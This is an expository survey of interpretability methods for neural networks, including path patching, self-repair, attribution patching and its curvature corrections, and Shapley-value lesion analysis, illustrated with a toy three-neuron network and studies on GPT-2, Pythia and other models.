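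Heimersheim and Nanda describe two cases that path patching can distinguish but ordinary patching of whole components can't. In the first, component A affects the output only through component B. In the second, A affects the output directly, and B takes A's output as input and boosts or cancels A's effect. Path patching can tell them apart because A has a direct effect on the output only in the second case. h1 and h3 are an example of the second case.

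### The indirect-object study

Wang and colleagues used path patching to explain how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, predicts the indirect object at the end of a sentence, such as "Mary" when Mary and John go to the store and John gives a drink to someone. They believed this was the largest attempt so far to explain a natural behaviour of a language model from start to finish. Over 100,000 examples, the correct name had a higher logit than the other name 99.3 percent of the time, and the difference averaged 3.56.

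Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits, replacing activations with those from sentences with three unrelated names. Only a few heads had a large direct effect on the metric. The three with the strongest positive effect, which they called name movers, gave an average of 59 percent of their attention to the correct name. To check that these heads copy names in general, they calculated the output each would produce if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. Two other heads, the negative name movers, attended to names in the same way but lowered their logits.

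To find out what makes the name movers attend to the right name, Wang and colleagues applied path patching to those heads' queries, the vectors that help determine which words a head attends to. This led them to four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, here "John"). When they replaced the output of all four, the name movers paid more attention to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The S-inhibition heads use information from heads that detect the repetition. Some of these attend from the second "John" to the first. Others, called induction heads, attend to the word after the first "John", with help from heads that copy information from each word to the next. Together, all these heads detect the repeated name, reduce attention to it and copy the other name.

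The circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed has 26 heads. With every other head mean-ablated at the relevant positions, it kept 87 percent of the logit difference. They also used the circuit to design inputs that would fool the model. When they added a sentence that repeated the correct name, "Mary", as well, the model preferred the wrong name 23 percent of the time, compared with 0.4 percent when the added sentence repeated "John" instead. This difference supports the claim that the model relies on detecting repetition, although Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of such simple examples without knowing the circuit.

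The most surprising result was that ablating all three name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5 percent. Other heads now had a large direct effect on the logits, and Wang and colleagues called the top eight "backup name movers". Four of these resembled the ordinary name movers. The other four behaved in various ways, including one that normally copied the repeated name.

The backups also showed that a circuit can match a model's performance while missing some of its components. A smaller circuit without the backups or the negative name movers reproduced the model's performance about as well as the full circuit did. Its gaps appeared only when Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from both the circuit and the model, because the model still had heads that the smaller circuit lacked. Even the full circuit failed a harder version of this test. A search for the heads whose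 removal would make the circuit and the model differ most found a set that left them 3.09 logits apart, or 87 percent of the original logit difference.

When Zhang and Nanda patched the same model's heads one at a time, the results depended on how they corrupted the prompt. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" revealed only one of the three name movers. Changing the first two names to random ones revealed all three with almost every variant of the method they tried. They also added random noise to the vector for the second "John", as in causal tracing, which others have used to choose where to edit a model. The noise disturbed the name movers themselves, so they split their attention almost evenly between the two names. Restoring the S-inhibition heads' clean activations recovered the whole logit difference when the corrupted prompt was an ordinary sentence, but only about half when the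 corruption was noise. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend corrupting prompts by swapping in similar words wherever possible.

### Self-repair

Researchers call it self-repair when later components make up for an ablation. No parameter changes, so this has nothing to do with repairing a faulty network. Rushing and Nanda measure it as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the ablated component's direct effect.

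If a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. For h1, the logit is y. Removing h1 leaves y unchanged even though h1 was adding 1, so self-repair is 0 − (−1) = 1 and the compensation is complete.

McGrath and colleagues studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, on 1,209 factual prompts. They ablated one layer's attention at a time and measured how the direct effects of later layers changed. In the middle of the network, where the reaction was strongest, later layers restored roughly 70 percent of the lost logit. Often a later attention layer contributed more than before, which they called the Hydra effect after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLP blocks, which normally push the leading answer down, also pushed it down less. Wang and colleagues had guessed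 that networks learn to compensate because of dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of the network, but this model was trained without it, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

Rushing and Nanda studied single heads on ordinary text and found self-repair in several model families. Its size varied much more than an average suggests. For the same head, compensation could be almost absent on one token and exceed the original loss on the next. By their rough estimate, normalisation alone made up for about 30 percent of a head's direct effect. A few neurons accounted for much of the rest, and these had usually been opposing the head before its removal. Rushing and Nanda illustrate this with one component that adds x to a logit and a later one that reads the first's output and adds −0.7x. Removing the first also removes the second's contribution, so the logit falls by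 only 0.3x. h1 and h3 are related in the same way, except that h3 cancels all of x.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair has a single explanation, which Rushing and Nanda doubted, and that later components already oppose the signal before anything is removed. If a later component opposed the signal all along, its contribution should change steadily as the signal weakens, whereas if it switched on only after a loss, its contribution should stay level at first and rise once the signal was weak enough. In the three-neuron network, h3's contribution to y rises linearly from −1 to 0 as h1 falls from 1 to 0.

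On the true-or-false task, Ahmad and colleagues varied the one or two neurons that carried about half the effect and measured 81 small units later in the network. For 68 of these units, the contribution to the answer had a clear slope, and lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at other doses between +1 and −1 fairly well. The slope was negative for 52 units, meaning they counteracted the signal. These proportions may not hold elsewhere, because the units were chosen for writing words related to truth or falsehood. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same rule, and all seven counteracted the signal. The evidence for the general claim still comes mainly from one task.

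There is other evidence that components oppose each other even when nothing is ablated. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers write to the residual stream during ordinary runs. In five of seven model families, each layer partly reversed the one before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 between their outputs. GPT-2, the best-known case of self-repair, was one of the two exceptions, so opposition between whole neighbouring layers can't be the only source of self-repair.

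The mix of causes also changes with model size. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ablated the heads that retrieve the correct name in indirect-object sentences. They split the compensation exactly into three parts: weaker suppression from heads that normally suppress the answer, changes in all other heads and MLP blocks, and normalisation. In GPT-2 XL, removing ten heads caused 0.97 logits of compensation, of which 0.32 came from weaker suppression, 0.51 from the other heads and MLP blocks, and 0.14 from normalisation.

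Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models after removing heads whose direct contributions totaled 0.5 logits. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, ended about 0.05 logits better than before, while the largest, with 12 billion, ended 0.38 logits worse. Judged by ablation alone, the same direct contribution would look slightly harmful in the small model and important in the large one. Gupta and colleagues trace much of the difference to the suppressing heads, which reduced the correct name's lead by about 1.1 logits in the small model but only 0.2 in the large one, so the large model had less suppression to lose when the other heads were removed.

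Self-repair makes it unclear what a component's true effect is. Rushing and Nanda ask whether a head is important if it writes strongly to the output but the network fully compensates for its removal. The total effect is the right measure for predicting what deleting the head would do, while the direct effect is the right one for explaining how the intact network got its answer. They think partial compensation does limited harm to circuit finding, because the most important heads usually stand out even after losing much of their measured effect.

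### Combinations and cost

A patching or ablation score is causal evidence, unlike a sum read off a single run. It measures how much a particular change to one component moved the output, given the chosen inputs and replacement. It doesn't show that the component does anything specific to the task. Li and Subramani found circuits of heads and MLP blocks for six tasks and removed them. On average, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing other tasks' circuits did. The gap was 5.4 points when they used a different method to find the circuits. The circuits shared many components, mostly MLP blocks that seem to matter regardless of the task.

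Changing one component at a time also misses the joint effects of components. On factual prompts, Zhang and Nanda restored several neighbouring MLP blocks of GPT-2 XL at once. At its peak, the joint effect was typically at least 20 percent larger than the sum of the separate effects, and with five blocks it was 75 percent larger in one setting. Redundancy causes larger errors. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three name mover heads from GPT-2 small, and the logit difference changed by only 0.28 from its original 2.57. When they also removed the eight backup heads, the total damage was 1.9 times the sum of the effects of removing each head separately.

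Gong and colleagues also proved that some backups cannot be detected by any method that examines components one by one in the intact network. They constructed a case in which a dormant backup and a useless component have the same activation, derivative and effect when removed, and differ only once the main component is gone. Gong and colleagues therefore remove the main components first and look for heads whose own removal now does more damage than before. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time with their method, and 67 percent with the best method that used only the intact network. Their method requires knowing the main components in advance. When they instead started by removing three other heads, which did similar damage, the method found the backups no better than chance.

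Testing components one at a time takes about one forward pass per component for each prompt. This is manageable for the heads and MLP blocks in the models that Li and Subramani studied, which number between 234 and 1,188 per model. But each model also has between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons, so scoring every neuron on 1,000 prompts would take hundreds of millions of runs. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka Attribution* that a complete account of how n components interact would require 2ⁿ runs, which for 234 components is a 71-digit number. Attribution patching avoids a separate run for each component by using derivatives to estimate the effect of each individual swap.

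## Estimating many effects at once from derivatives

Backpropagation computes the derivative of an output with respect to every weight and activation in a single backward pass. A derivative describes the effect of a slight change, but removing a component is a much larger change. If the output changed at a constant rate, multiplying the derivative by the size of the change would give the exact effect.

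LeCun, Denker and Solla used derivatives to choose which weights to delete from a trained network in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990). The first derivative of the loss was little help, because training had already brought it close to zero for every weight. They used the second derivative, which measures how sharply the loss curves upwards on either side of the trained value:

saliency of a weight = ½ × second derivative × weight².

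A weight of 0.1 with a second derivative of 100 has a saliency of 0.5, while a weight of 1 with a second derivative of 0.2 has a saliency of 0.1. Deleting the larger weight should therefore do less damage. The method ignores interactions between weights to reduce computation.

For an activation on a single input, the first derivative of a metric such as a logit difference usually isn't zero. Multiplying this derivative by the activation estimates how much the metric would fall if we set the activation to zero. In the three-neuron network, raising h1 slightly raises y directly, but it also raises h3 by the same amount, which cancels the increase in y. The derivative is 1 − 1 = 0, so h1 scores zero, and so does h2. These scores match the effect of removing either neuron alone but miss the effect of removing both.

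### Integrated gradients and conductance

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed integrated gradients in 2017 to deal with inputs that matter even though the derivative is zero at their actual values. Their method starts from a baseline, moves in a straight line to the actual values, and averages the derivative along the way:

credit = (actual value − baseline value) × average derivative along the path.

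Suppose h1 and h2 rise together from 0 to 1. Until both reach ½, h3 stays at 0 and the derivative of y with respect to h1 is 1. After that, h3 is active and the derivative is 0. The derivative averages ½ over the path, so h1 and h2 get ½ each, which adds up to the whole output of 1. Integrated gradients always add up to the difference between the outputs at the two ends of the path.

The equal split depends on moving both neurons together. If h1 rises to 1 before h2 moves, h1 gets all the credit. If only h1 moves while h2 stays at 1, the derivative is 0 throughout and h1 gets no credit, the same result as removing h1.

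Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan extended the method to neurons inside a network in *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018). As the network's input moves along the path, they multiply each small change in a neuron's activation by the derivative of the output at that point. They call the sum of these products the neuron's conductance. Along the path where h1 and h2 rise together, h1 has a conductance of ½. The conductance of h3 is −1, because it rises from 0 to 1 in the second half of the path and this rise lowers the output.

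### Attribution patching

Suppose we patch one component. Let a be its current activation, a + δ the activation from the other input, and M the metric as a function of this one activation, with later components free to react. A first-order Taylor approximation extends the slope at a in a straight line:

M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ δ · (gradient of M at a).

The left side is the effect that activation patching measures, and the right side is the attribution patching estimate, which Nanda developed for language models in *Attribution Patching*. One forward pass on each of the two inputs gives δ for every component, and one backward pass gives every gradient, so three passes are enough to estimate the effects of all components. Nanda estimated that, for GPT-2 XL and a 100-token prompt, this is about 30,000 times faster than swapping each head at each position separately.

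In the three-neuron network, the estimates are right for one neuron and wrong for two:

| Change | Actual change in y | Sum of the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| h1 from 1 to 0, with h2 at 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both from 1 to 0 | −1 | 0 |
| h1 from 0 to 1, with h2 at 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both from 0 to 1 | 1 | 2 |

The zero for h1 correctly predicts the result of patching h1 alone, so attribution patching has the same problem with redundancy as patching itself. In GPT-2 small, however, Nanda noticed that attribution patching can give a large score to a head whose backups would compensate fully for its loss. The backups respond by shifting their attention, which changes nonlinearly, so the derivative at the starting point doesn't reflect the final shift. The large score can even have the wrong sign, so it can serve as a warning only by luck.

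On the indirect-object task, the approximation worked well for the outputs of heads and for their queries, keys and values, but badly for the whole residual stream and for the first MLP block. Normalisation is probably part of the reason, since changing one head's output alters the stream only slightly, while replacing the whole stream is a large change. Nanda therefore recommends attribution patching for generating hypotheses that slower experiments can check.

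In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) used it this way on six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They scored every MLP neuron on 46 tasks involving language, formal reasoning, social reasoning or physical reasoning, and kept the top 0.1 percent for each task. Tasks from the same domain shared 12.9 percent of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0 percent for tasks from different domains. When they replaced the selected neurons' activations with those from altered versions of the problems, accuracy fell by 25.9 percent on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5 percent on tasks in other domains. This confirms that the selected neurons matter as a group, but not that their individual scores are accurate.

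Attribution patching also works for single connections, where it is called edge attribution patching (EAP). The estimate is the change in the sending component's output multiplied by the gradient at the receiving component's input. GPT-2 small has 32,491 such connections between its heads, MLP blocks, input and output. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy removed the connections with the lowest scores. This method was better at finding circuits than earlier automated searches.

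### Flat regions and cancelling effects

The most harmful errors are near-zero scores for important components, because nobody will check those components. A high score for an unimportant component leads to only one extra patching run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, looked for important components with near-zero scores in Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and found two common causes of the error.

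One is saturated attention. If a head gives 99 percent of its attention to one word, a slight change to its query barely changes that percentage, so the gradient is tiny, even though swapping in the query from another prompt could redirect the head completely. Kramár and colleagues solve this by calculating the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the steps that follow. Doing this for every query and key takes less computation than two forward passes.

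The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component adds 10 to the metric directly and subtracts 9 through later layers, for a total effect of 1. If the linear approximation overstates the indirect part by 10 percent, the estimate is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true value. To expose such cases, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and average the absolute values of the results. In one test on Pythia-12B, this greatly improved the scores of three badly underrated neurons. Two of them had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects.

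Blocking the gradient through h3 in the three-neuron network gives h1 a score of 1. That score wrongly predicts the effect of removing h1, and the experimenter would discard h1 again after a patching run. But the score still identifies a neuron that contributes to the output and has a backup.

Attribution patching with both fixes is called AtP\*. Kramár and colleagues compared it with plain attribution patching and with methods that patch components in groups, counting how many forward passes each needed to find and confirm the components with the largest effects. Plain attribution patching beat all the grouping methods, and the fixes usually improved it further. It did only slightly worse on two unrelated passages of text than on matched prompts. They also patched random subsets of the low-scoring components to put a statistical limit on the largest effect they could have missed. This limit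 assumes that effects roughly add up when components change together.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, dealt with flat regions by combining EAP with integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the token vectors of the two prompts in several proportions, runs the model on each blend, and averages the gradients. It then multiplies the average by the full change in the sending component's output. Unlike conductance, EAP-IG doesn't pair each gradient with the change in output over that step, so its scores needn't add up to the total change in the metric.

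Five blends were enough in practice, so EAP-IG in theory takes about five times as much computation as EAP. The original version takes its gradients at the end of each step. *What Drives Representation Steering* (2026) takes them at the midpoint, which requires no extra computation, and notes that the error then shrinks with the square of the number of steps. Doubling the steps therefore cuts the error to about a quarter instead of a half.

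EAP-IG also works with metrics for which plain EAP fails completely, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's predicted probabilities have moved from the original ones. Before any intervention they haven't moved, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero and every gradient is zero too, as with the trained weights in *Optimal Brain Damage*. On a blended input the gradients are no longer zero. On many of the six tasks that Hanna and colleagues tried with GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits reproduced the model's behaviour better than EAP's did, though circuits based on real patching sometimes did better than both.

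### Conserving credit between layers

Relevance propagation also passes credit backwards through the network, but it replaces the gradient with rules that distribute all the credit each neuron receives among its inputs. A common rule divides the credit in proportion to how much each input contributed to the neuron.

In the three-neuron network, this rule gives h1 and h2 a total of 0 each and assigns all the credit to the constant in h3, as the signed paths of an attribution graph do. If we don't let constants receive credit, we instead split h3's credit of −1 equally between h1 and h2. Each also receives 1 directly from the output, so both end with ½. Both rules conserve credit, so conservation alone doesn't determine how much h1 should get.

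Conservation makes a bigger difference with curved functions such as SiLU, which many recent language models use. SiLU multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1 that grows with the input. At an input of about −1.28, the curve is flat, so the gradient is zero and passes back no credit, even though the output is about −0.28. Relevance propagation can instead use the ratio of output to input, here about 0.22. Multiplying this ratio by the input always gives the output, so relevance propagation passes back all the credit.

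Jafari, Eberle and colleagues introduced relevance patching (RelP) in 2025. It uses the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with coefficients from relevance propagation.

These patching methods need a second prompt to supply the replacement activations. *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that EAP and EAP-IG require this prompt to be aligned with the first. For ordinary text, there may be no obvious choice of second prompt. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) avoid the need for one in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*. They pass the unembedding vector of the predicted token backwards through the layers, using the activations from one forward pass. A component's score is the dot product of its output with the vector that arrives at its position. This extends direct logit attribution to include a component's effects through later layers.

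Someone still has to choose how to divide credit between the values a head or neuron carries and the parts that control it, such as queries and keys. The method's approximation for attention also breaks conservation. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Jantsch and colleagues blanked out either the highest-scoring words of a prompt or all the others. On factual prompts, their method scored 28.1 on the combined results, compared with 19.6 for the next best. These results concern the method's scores for input words and may not carry over to heads and neurons.

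### Correcting for curvature

Suppose a metric is M(a) = a², and a swap changes a from 3 to 1. The slope at 3 is 6, so attribution patching predicts a change of 6 × (−2) = −12. The actual change is 1 − 9 = −8. The estimate is off by 4 because the slope falls from 6 to 2 as a goes from 3 to 1.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error for any component as

actual change − estimated change = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder.

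H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the entries of the activation. The number δᵀHδ measures how quickly the slope changes in the direction of the swap. In the example, H is 2 and δ is −2, so the first term is ½ × 2 × 4 = 4 and there is no remainder. In a real network, the remainder can grow with the cube of the size of the swap.

The relevant curvature is that of the whole network after the component. The curvature of a neuron's own activation function is much easier to calculate but nearly useless for correcting estimates. Zhang and Wang found that the network's curvature was 2 to 66 times the neuron's own across three model families, and the correlation between them was only 0.04. Correcting estimates with the neuron's own curvature produced errors of more than 750 percent, worse than no correction. They argue that earlier fixes, including AtP\*,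 fall short because they consider only the nonlinear function next to the component.

The correction needs only the product Hδ. To get it, the program computes the gradient, takes its dot product with δ, and differentiates the result. This avoids calculating the whole Hessian, which would be impractical because an activation with 1,000 entries has a Hessian with a million. For Pythia-410M, this method took 2.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.8 for plain attribution patching.

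If the swap is large, a single correction can overshoot. The multi-step version divides the swap into K equal steps and recalculates the slope and curvature at the start of each. The upper bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/K², so using five steps instead of one reduces the bound to 1/25 of its original size.

Zhang and Wang also define a reliability score, which is the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate:

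reliability score = |½ δᵀHδ| / |estimated change|.

In the example it is 4/12, or about 0.33. Despite the name, a high score means the estimate is unreliable, and a score near 1 means it may have the wrong sign. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89 percent of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. But it flagged 40 percent of all components, and only about a third of those had errors that large.

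Zhang and Wang propose correcting only the flagged components to save time. This saves little time for the one-step correction, because calculating the reliability score already involves calculating the correction. The score is more useful for deciding which components to correct with several steps or test with a real patching run.

### How much the correction helps

The main tests compared the estimated effects of attention heads with the effects measured by activation patching. The table gives the average error for the five heads with the largest effects, as a percentage of the range of effects across all heads.

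| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual prompts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual prompts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |

The best result among the larger models was on Llama-3.1-8B, where five steps cut the error by 82 percent. On Pythia-410M, the swaps were so large that a single step more than doubled the error.

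The results on the factual prompts are harder to explain. Zhang and Wang also tried integrated gradients on each head separately, which should reproduce the real effect given enough steps. With ten steps, this left an error of 40.6 percent on Gemma-2-2B, almost the same as the five-step correction. Since two different ways of accounting for curvature left nearly the same error, something other than curvature is probably causing most of what remains.

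How much the correction helps also depends on where in a neuron the experimenter makes the swap. In Pythia-410M, the median error for neurons was 35 percent when the swap replaced the input to the activation function and 4 percent when it replaced the output. Correction reduced the larger error by two thirds but hardly changed the smaller one. Swapping the output, as Kramár and colleagues did, avoids most of the error without extra computation.

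More accurate scores should also make it easier to find circuits. Zhang and Wang ranked the heads by score and compared the top ones with the top heads under real patching. For GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, the correction raised the overlap among the top 20 heads from 95 to 100 percent. One head that detects repeated names had the seventh-largest effect under real patching, but attribution patching ranked it 27th because it estimated the effect as 0.17 instead of 0.77. The correction raised the head to 12th.

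The gain was larger when GPT-2 small had to complete a range of years with a later year, where the five-step correction raised overlap among the top five heads from 70 to 83 percent. The ranking of all heads barely changed in any of the tests, so the correction mostly helps with a few heads near the cut-off. In tests of whole circuits, the multi-step scores beat both EAP and EAP-IG on two measures of faithfulness in five of six settings. The comparison of rankings treats single-head patching as the truth, so if patching misses a backup head, scores that also miss it would be counted as correct.

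### When the correction cannot help

The correction assumes that the metric curves smoothly. The three-neuron network consists of straight pieces joined at a kink, so its Hessian is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it doesn't exist. Suppose h2 is 0.5 instead of 1. Then h3 is 0.5 and y is still 1. Removing h1 switches h3 off and lowers y to 0.5, but the slope and the Hessian are both zero at the starting point, so the estimate is 0 with or without the correction. Five steps give −0.4, close to the true −0.5, but only because the last two steps start beyond the kink, where the slope is 1. The Hessian is zero at the start of every step, so it doesn't contribute to this estimate either.

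Smooth functions don't have this problem. If we replace h3 with the product h1 × h2, the network is still an OR gate for activations of 0 and 1:

y = h1 + h2 − h1 × h2.

When both neurons are at 1, both slopes are zero. Each neuron's own second derivative is also zero, but the mixed second derivative, which measures how h2 changes the slope for h1, is −1. The Hessian term is therefore −1 for removing both neurons and 0 for removing only h1, and both values are exactly right.

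If a program takes the shortcut of calculating one Hessian-vector product for all components at once, each component's share also includes its interactions with all the others. In this network, h1 and h2 would each get a correction of −½, even though removing either one alone changes nothing. Zhang and Wang say this shortcut is why their method can handle large models, but they criticize EAP-IG for mixing components in the same way.

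The interactions can be far larger than the curvature the correction is meant to measure. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, compared the two on the indirect-object task in Qwen3-8B. For the median head, the combined interactions were 5.8 times as large as its own curvature in a group of 32 heads, and 77 times as large among all 1,152 heads.

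Calculating the product separately for each component avoids the mixing but takes much longer. On the same task in Gemma-2-9B, Zhang and colleagues spent 169 seconds per layer on the five-step correction for 256 neurons, while patching all 14,336 neurons in the layer took 125 seconds. The correction reduced the total error only from 1.47 to 1.31 percent of the total effect.

Zhang and colleagues improved their estimates by using real patching runs on some neurons to correct the estimates for the rest. They patched 256 neurons per layer, including a representative sample of 64, and added the sample's median error to the estimate for every unpatched neuron. This works because the errors on one prompt tend to have the same sign. The correction reduced the error to 0.95 percent in 2.7 seconds per layer. Some of the shared error may be numerical, since a small inaccuracy in the metric for the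 unpatched run would shift every measured effect equally. But most of the gain remained when they recalculated the model's last step at higher precision.

Errors also recur from one prompt to the next. On factual prompts, Zhang and colleagues learned each head's typical error from 50 prompts and used it to correct the head's average effect on 100 others, which cut the error by 75 to 79 percent in two models. On the indirect-object task, the same procedure increased the error by 52 percent in Qwen2.5-7B. A possible reason is that they had measured mostly heads with high scores, and a head's errors on prompts where it scores high may not be typical of its errors overall.

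## Scoring components by removing them in many combinations

Removing neurons one at a time can't distinguish h1 and h2 in the three-neuron network from two useless neurons. Removing them in combination can, but it gives a separate result for every combination, and those results then have to be turned into one score per neuron.

The best-known rule for scoring components this way comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's earnings among members whose usefulness depends on who else is present. Members join one at a time, and each gets credit for how much the earnings change when they join. That change depends on who joined earlier, so Shapley averaged it over every possible order. In a network, the members are components, the earnings are the output metric, and components that haven't joined yet are ablated.

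Three neurons can join in six orders. The table shows how much each neuron changes y when it joins, with ablated neurons set to 0.

| Order of joining | h1 | h2 | h3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1, h2, h3 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| h1, h3, h2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| h2, h1, h3 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| h2, h3, h1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| h3, h1, h2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| h3, h2, h1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 2/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 |

The averages are the Shapley values, and they add up to the output of 1. Many orders lead to the same subtraction, so the usual formula sums over sets of components instead:

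credit of i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)].

Here n is the number of components, S runs over every set that doesn't contain i, |S| is the size of that set, and v is the metric when only the components in a given set are intact. The fraction in front is the share of orders in which exactly the components in S join before i. Adding h3 changes the metric only when S is {h1, h2}. The fraction for that set is 1/3 and the change is −1, so h3's score is −1/3.

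### Why this average

Shapley's formula is the only one that meets four conditions, often called axioms:

- The scores add up to the metric for the whole network, measured from its value when every component is ablated.
- Two components that are interchangeable in every combination get the same score.
- A component that never makes a difference gets zero.
- If one metric is the sum of two others, each component's score for it is the sum of its scores for those two.

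In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) give a practical reason to want the last condition. If several hospitals use the same network but can't share patient data, each can score the components on its own patients. Adding up a component's scores from all the hospitals then gives its score for all patients together.

The conditions are enough to find the scores of the three-neuron network without listing any orders. Let a1 be 1 when h1 is intact and 0 when it is ablated, and define a2 and a3 in the same way. Then

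y = a1 + a2 − a1 × a2 × a3.

The term a1 depends only on h1, so h1 gets all of it. Likewise, h2 gets all of a2. The last term subtracts 1 only when all three neurons are intact. The neurons are interchangeable in this term, so each gets −1/3. The totals are 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3, as before.

In this form, the methods differ only in how they assign this last term. Adding up what each neuron writes to the output assigns the whole −1 to h3. Removing neurons one at a time assigns the whole −1 to each of them, which is why h1 gets 1 − 1 = 0. Shapley's formula assigns a third of the −1 to each neuron.

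Even the Shapley values change if we choose different players. Suppose we always compute h3 normally and divide the credit only between h1 and h2. The output is then a1 + a2 − a1 × a2. h1 and h2 split the joint term equally, so each gets 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. This happens to equal the score from integrated gradients when both neurons rise together.

### Lesions in brains and small networks

Neuroscientists who study brains by damaging them usually damage one part at a time. In *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (2004), Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues introduced multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis (MSA), which calculates Shapley values from experiments that disable several parts at once. They applied it to a model of the neurons that control a lamprey's swimming and to experiments that had temporarily switched off areas of cats' brains by cooling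 them.

Biologists can rarely test every combination. In *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005) reanalysed experiments in which a laser had destroyed sensory neurons in the worm *C. elegans*. The experiments covered eight pairs of neurons but only 31 of the 256 possible combinations, so they trained a statistical model on the 31 results to predict the rest. The model explained 65 to 80 percent of the variation in results held back from training, depending on the chemical the worms were seeking. The Shapley values should be more accurate than the individual predictions because they average many of them, and errors tend to cancel unless they are mostly in the same direction.

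One pair of neurons, ASE, contributed most to finding all four chemicals analysed. Another pair, ASH, had a negative score, meaning worms found the chemicals better on average without it. Later experiments found that ASH helps worms avoid toxins, which plausibly explains the negative score.

Kaufman and colleagues also wrote a system's performance as a sum of joint terms, like the formula with a1, a2 and a3 above. For five yeast genes involved in DNA repair, the full sum has 32 terms. After they dropped the small ones, every remaining term contained the gene *RAD18*, so the simplified formula predicts no repair without it, a dependence that scores for single genes can't express.

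Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared single and combined removals in a small network that played the arcade game Space Invaders. The intact network averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play. Silencing neuron 0 had little effect on the score, but cutting one of its 11 connections, its connection to itself, hurt performance more than cutting any other connection in the network.

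They then estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders, and neuron 0 ranked first. Most of its credit came from its connection to itself. The earlier result probably occurred because silencing the neuron removed both this connection and a harmful one from an input with a negative Shapley value.

Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single removals give biased results. That is fair if the aim is to measure a neuron's average contribution across many damaged networks. But silencing only neuron 0 changes very little, and a single removal measures that effect correctly.

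### Neuron Shapley

Exact Shapley values are infeasible to compute for large networks. Inception-v3, an image classifier from Google, has 17,216 filters, small groups of weights that each respond to one pattern wherever it occurs in a picture. These filters have 2^17,216 possible combinations. Ghorbani and Zou made it feasible to estimate the values by combining three approximations.

The basic method samples random orders of the filters. For each order, it starts with the intact network, removes the filters one after another, and records how much accuracy drops with each removal. A filter's score is the average drop in accuracy when it is removed, taken over many orders. Removing a filter means fixing its output at its average over a set of images.

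They also stop removing filters in a given order once accuracy falls below a threshold, and they assign the remaining filters a contribution of zero for that order. This makes the calculation almost ten times faster, but it also means that the scores reflect only removals from networks that still work to some extent.

The last approximation stops measuring filters once their rank is clear. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after a gambler deciding which slot machines to keep trying. To find the 100 most important filters, Ghorbani and Zou tracked a margin of error for each filter's score and stopped measuring a filter once the 100th-highest score fell outside that margin. On SqueezeNet, a smaller network with 2,976 filters, most filters needed fewer than 10,000 measurements instead of about 100,000. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.988 with the ranking from plain sampling.

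In Inception-v3, most scores were close to zero and a few were large. Removing the 10 highest-scoring filters lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, from 74 to 38 percent. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 8 percent, while removing 20 random filters had no effect. The most important filters were more common in early layers, where they responded to simple properties such as dark areas or vertical stripes.

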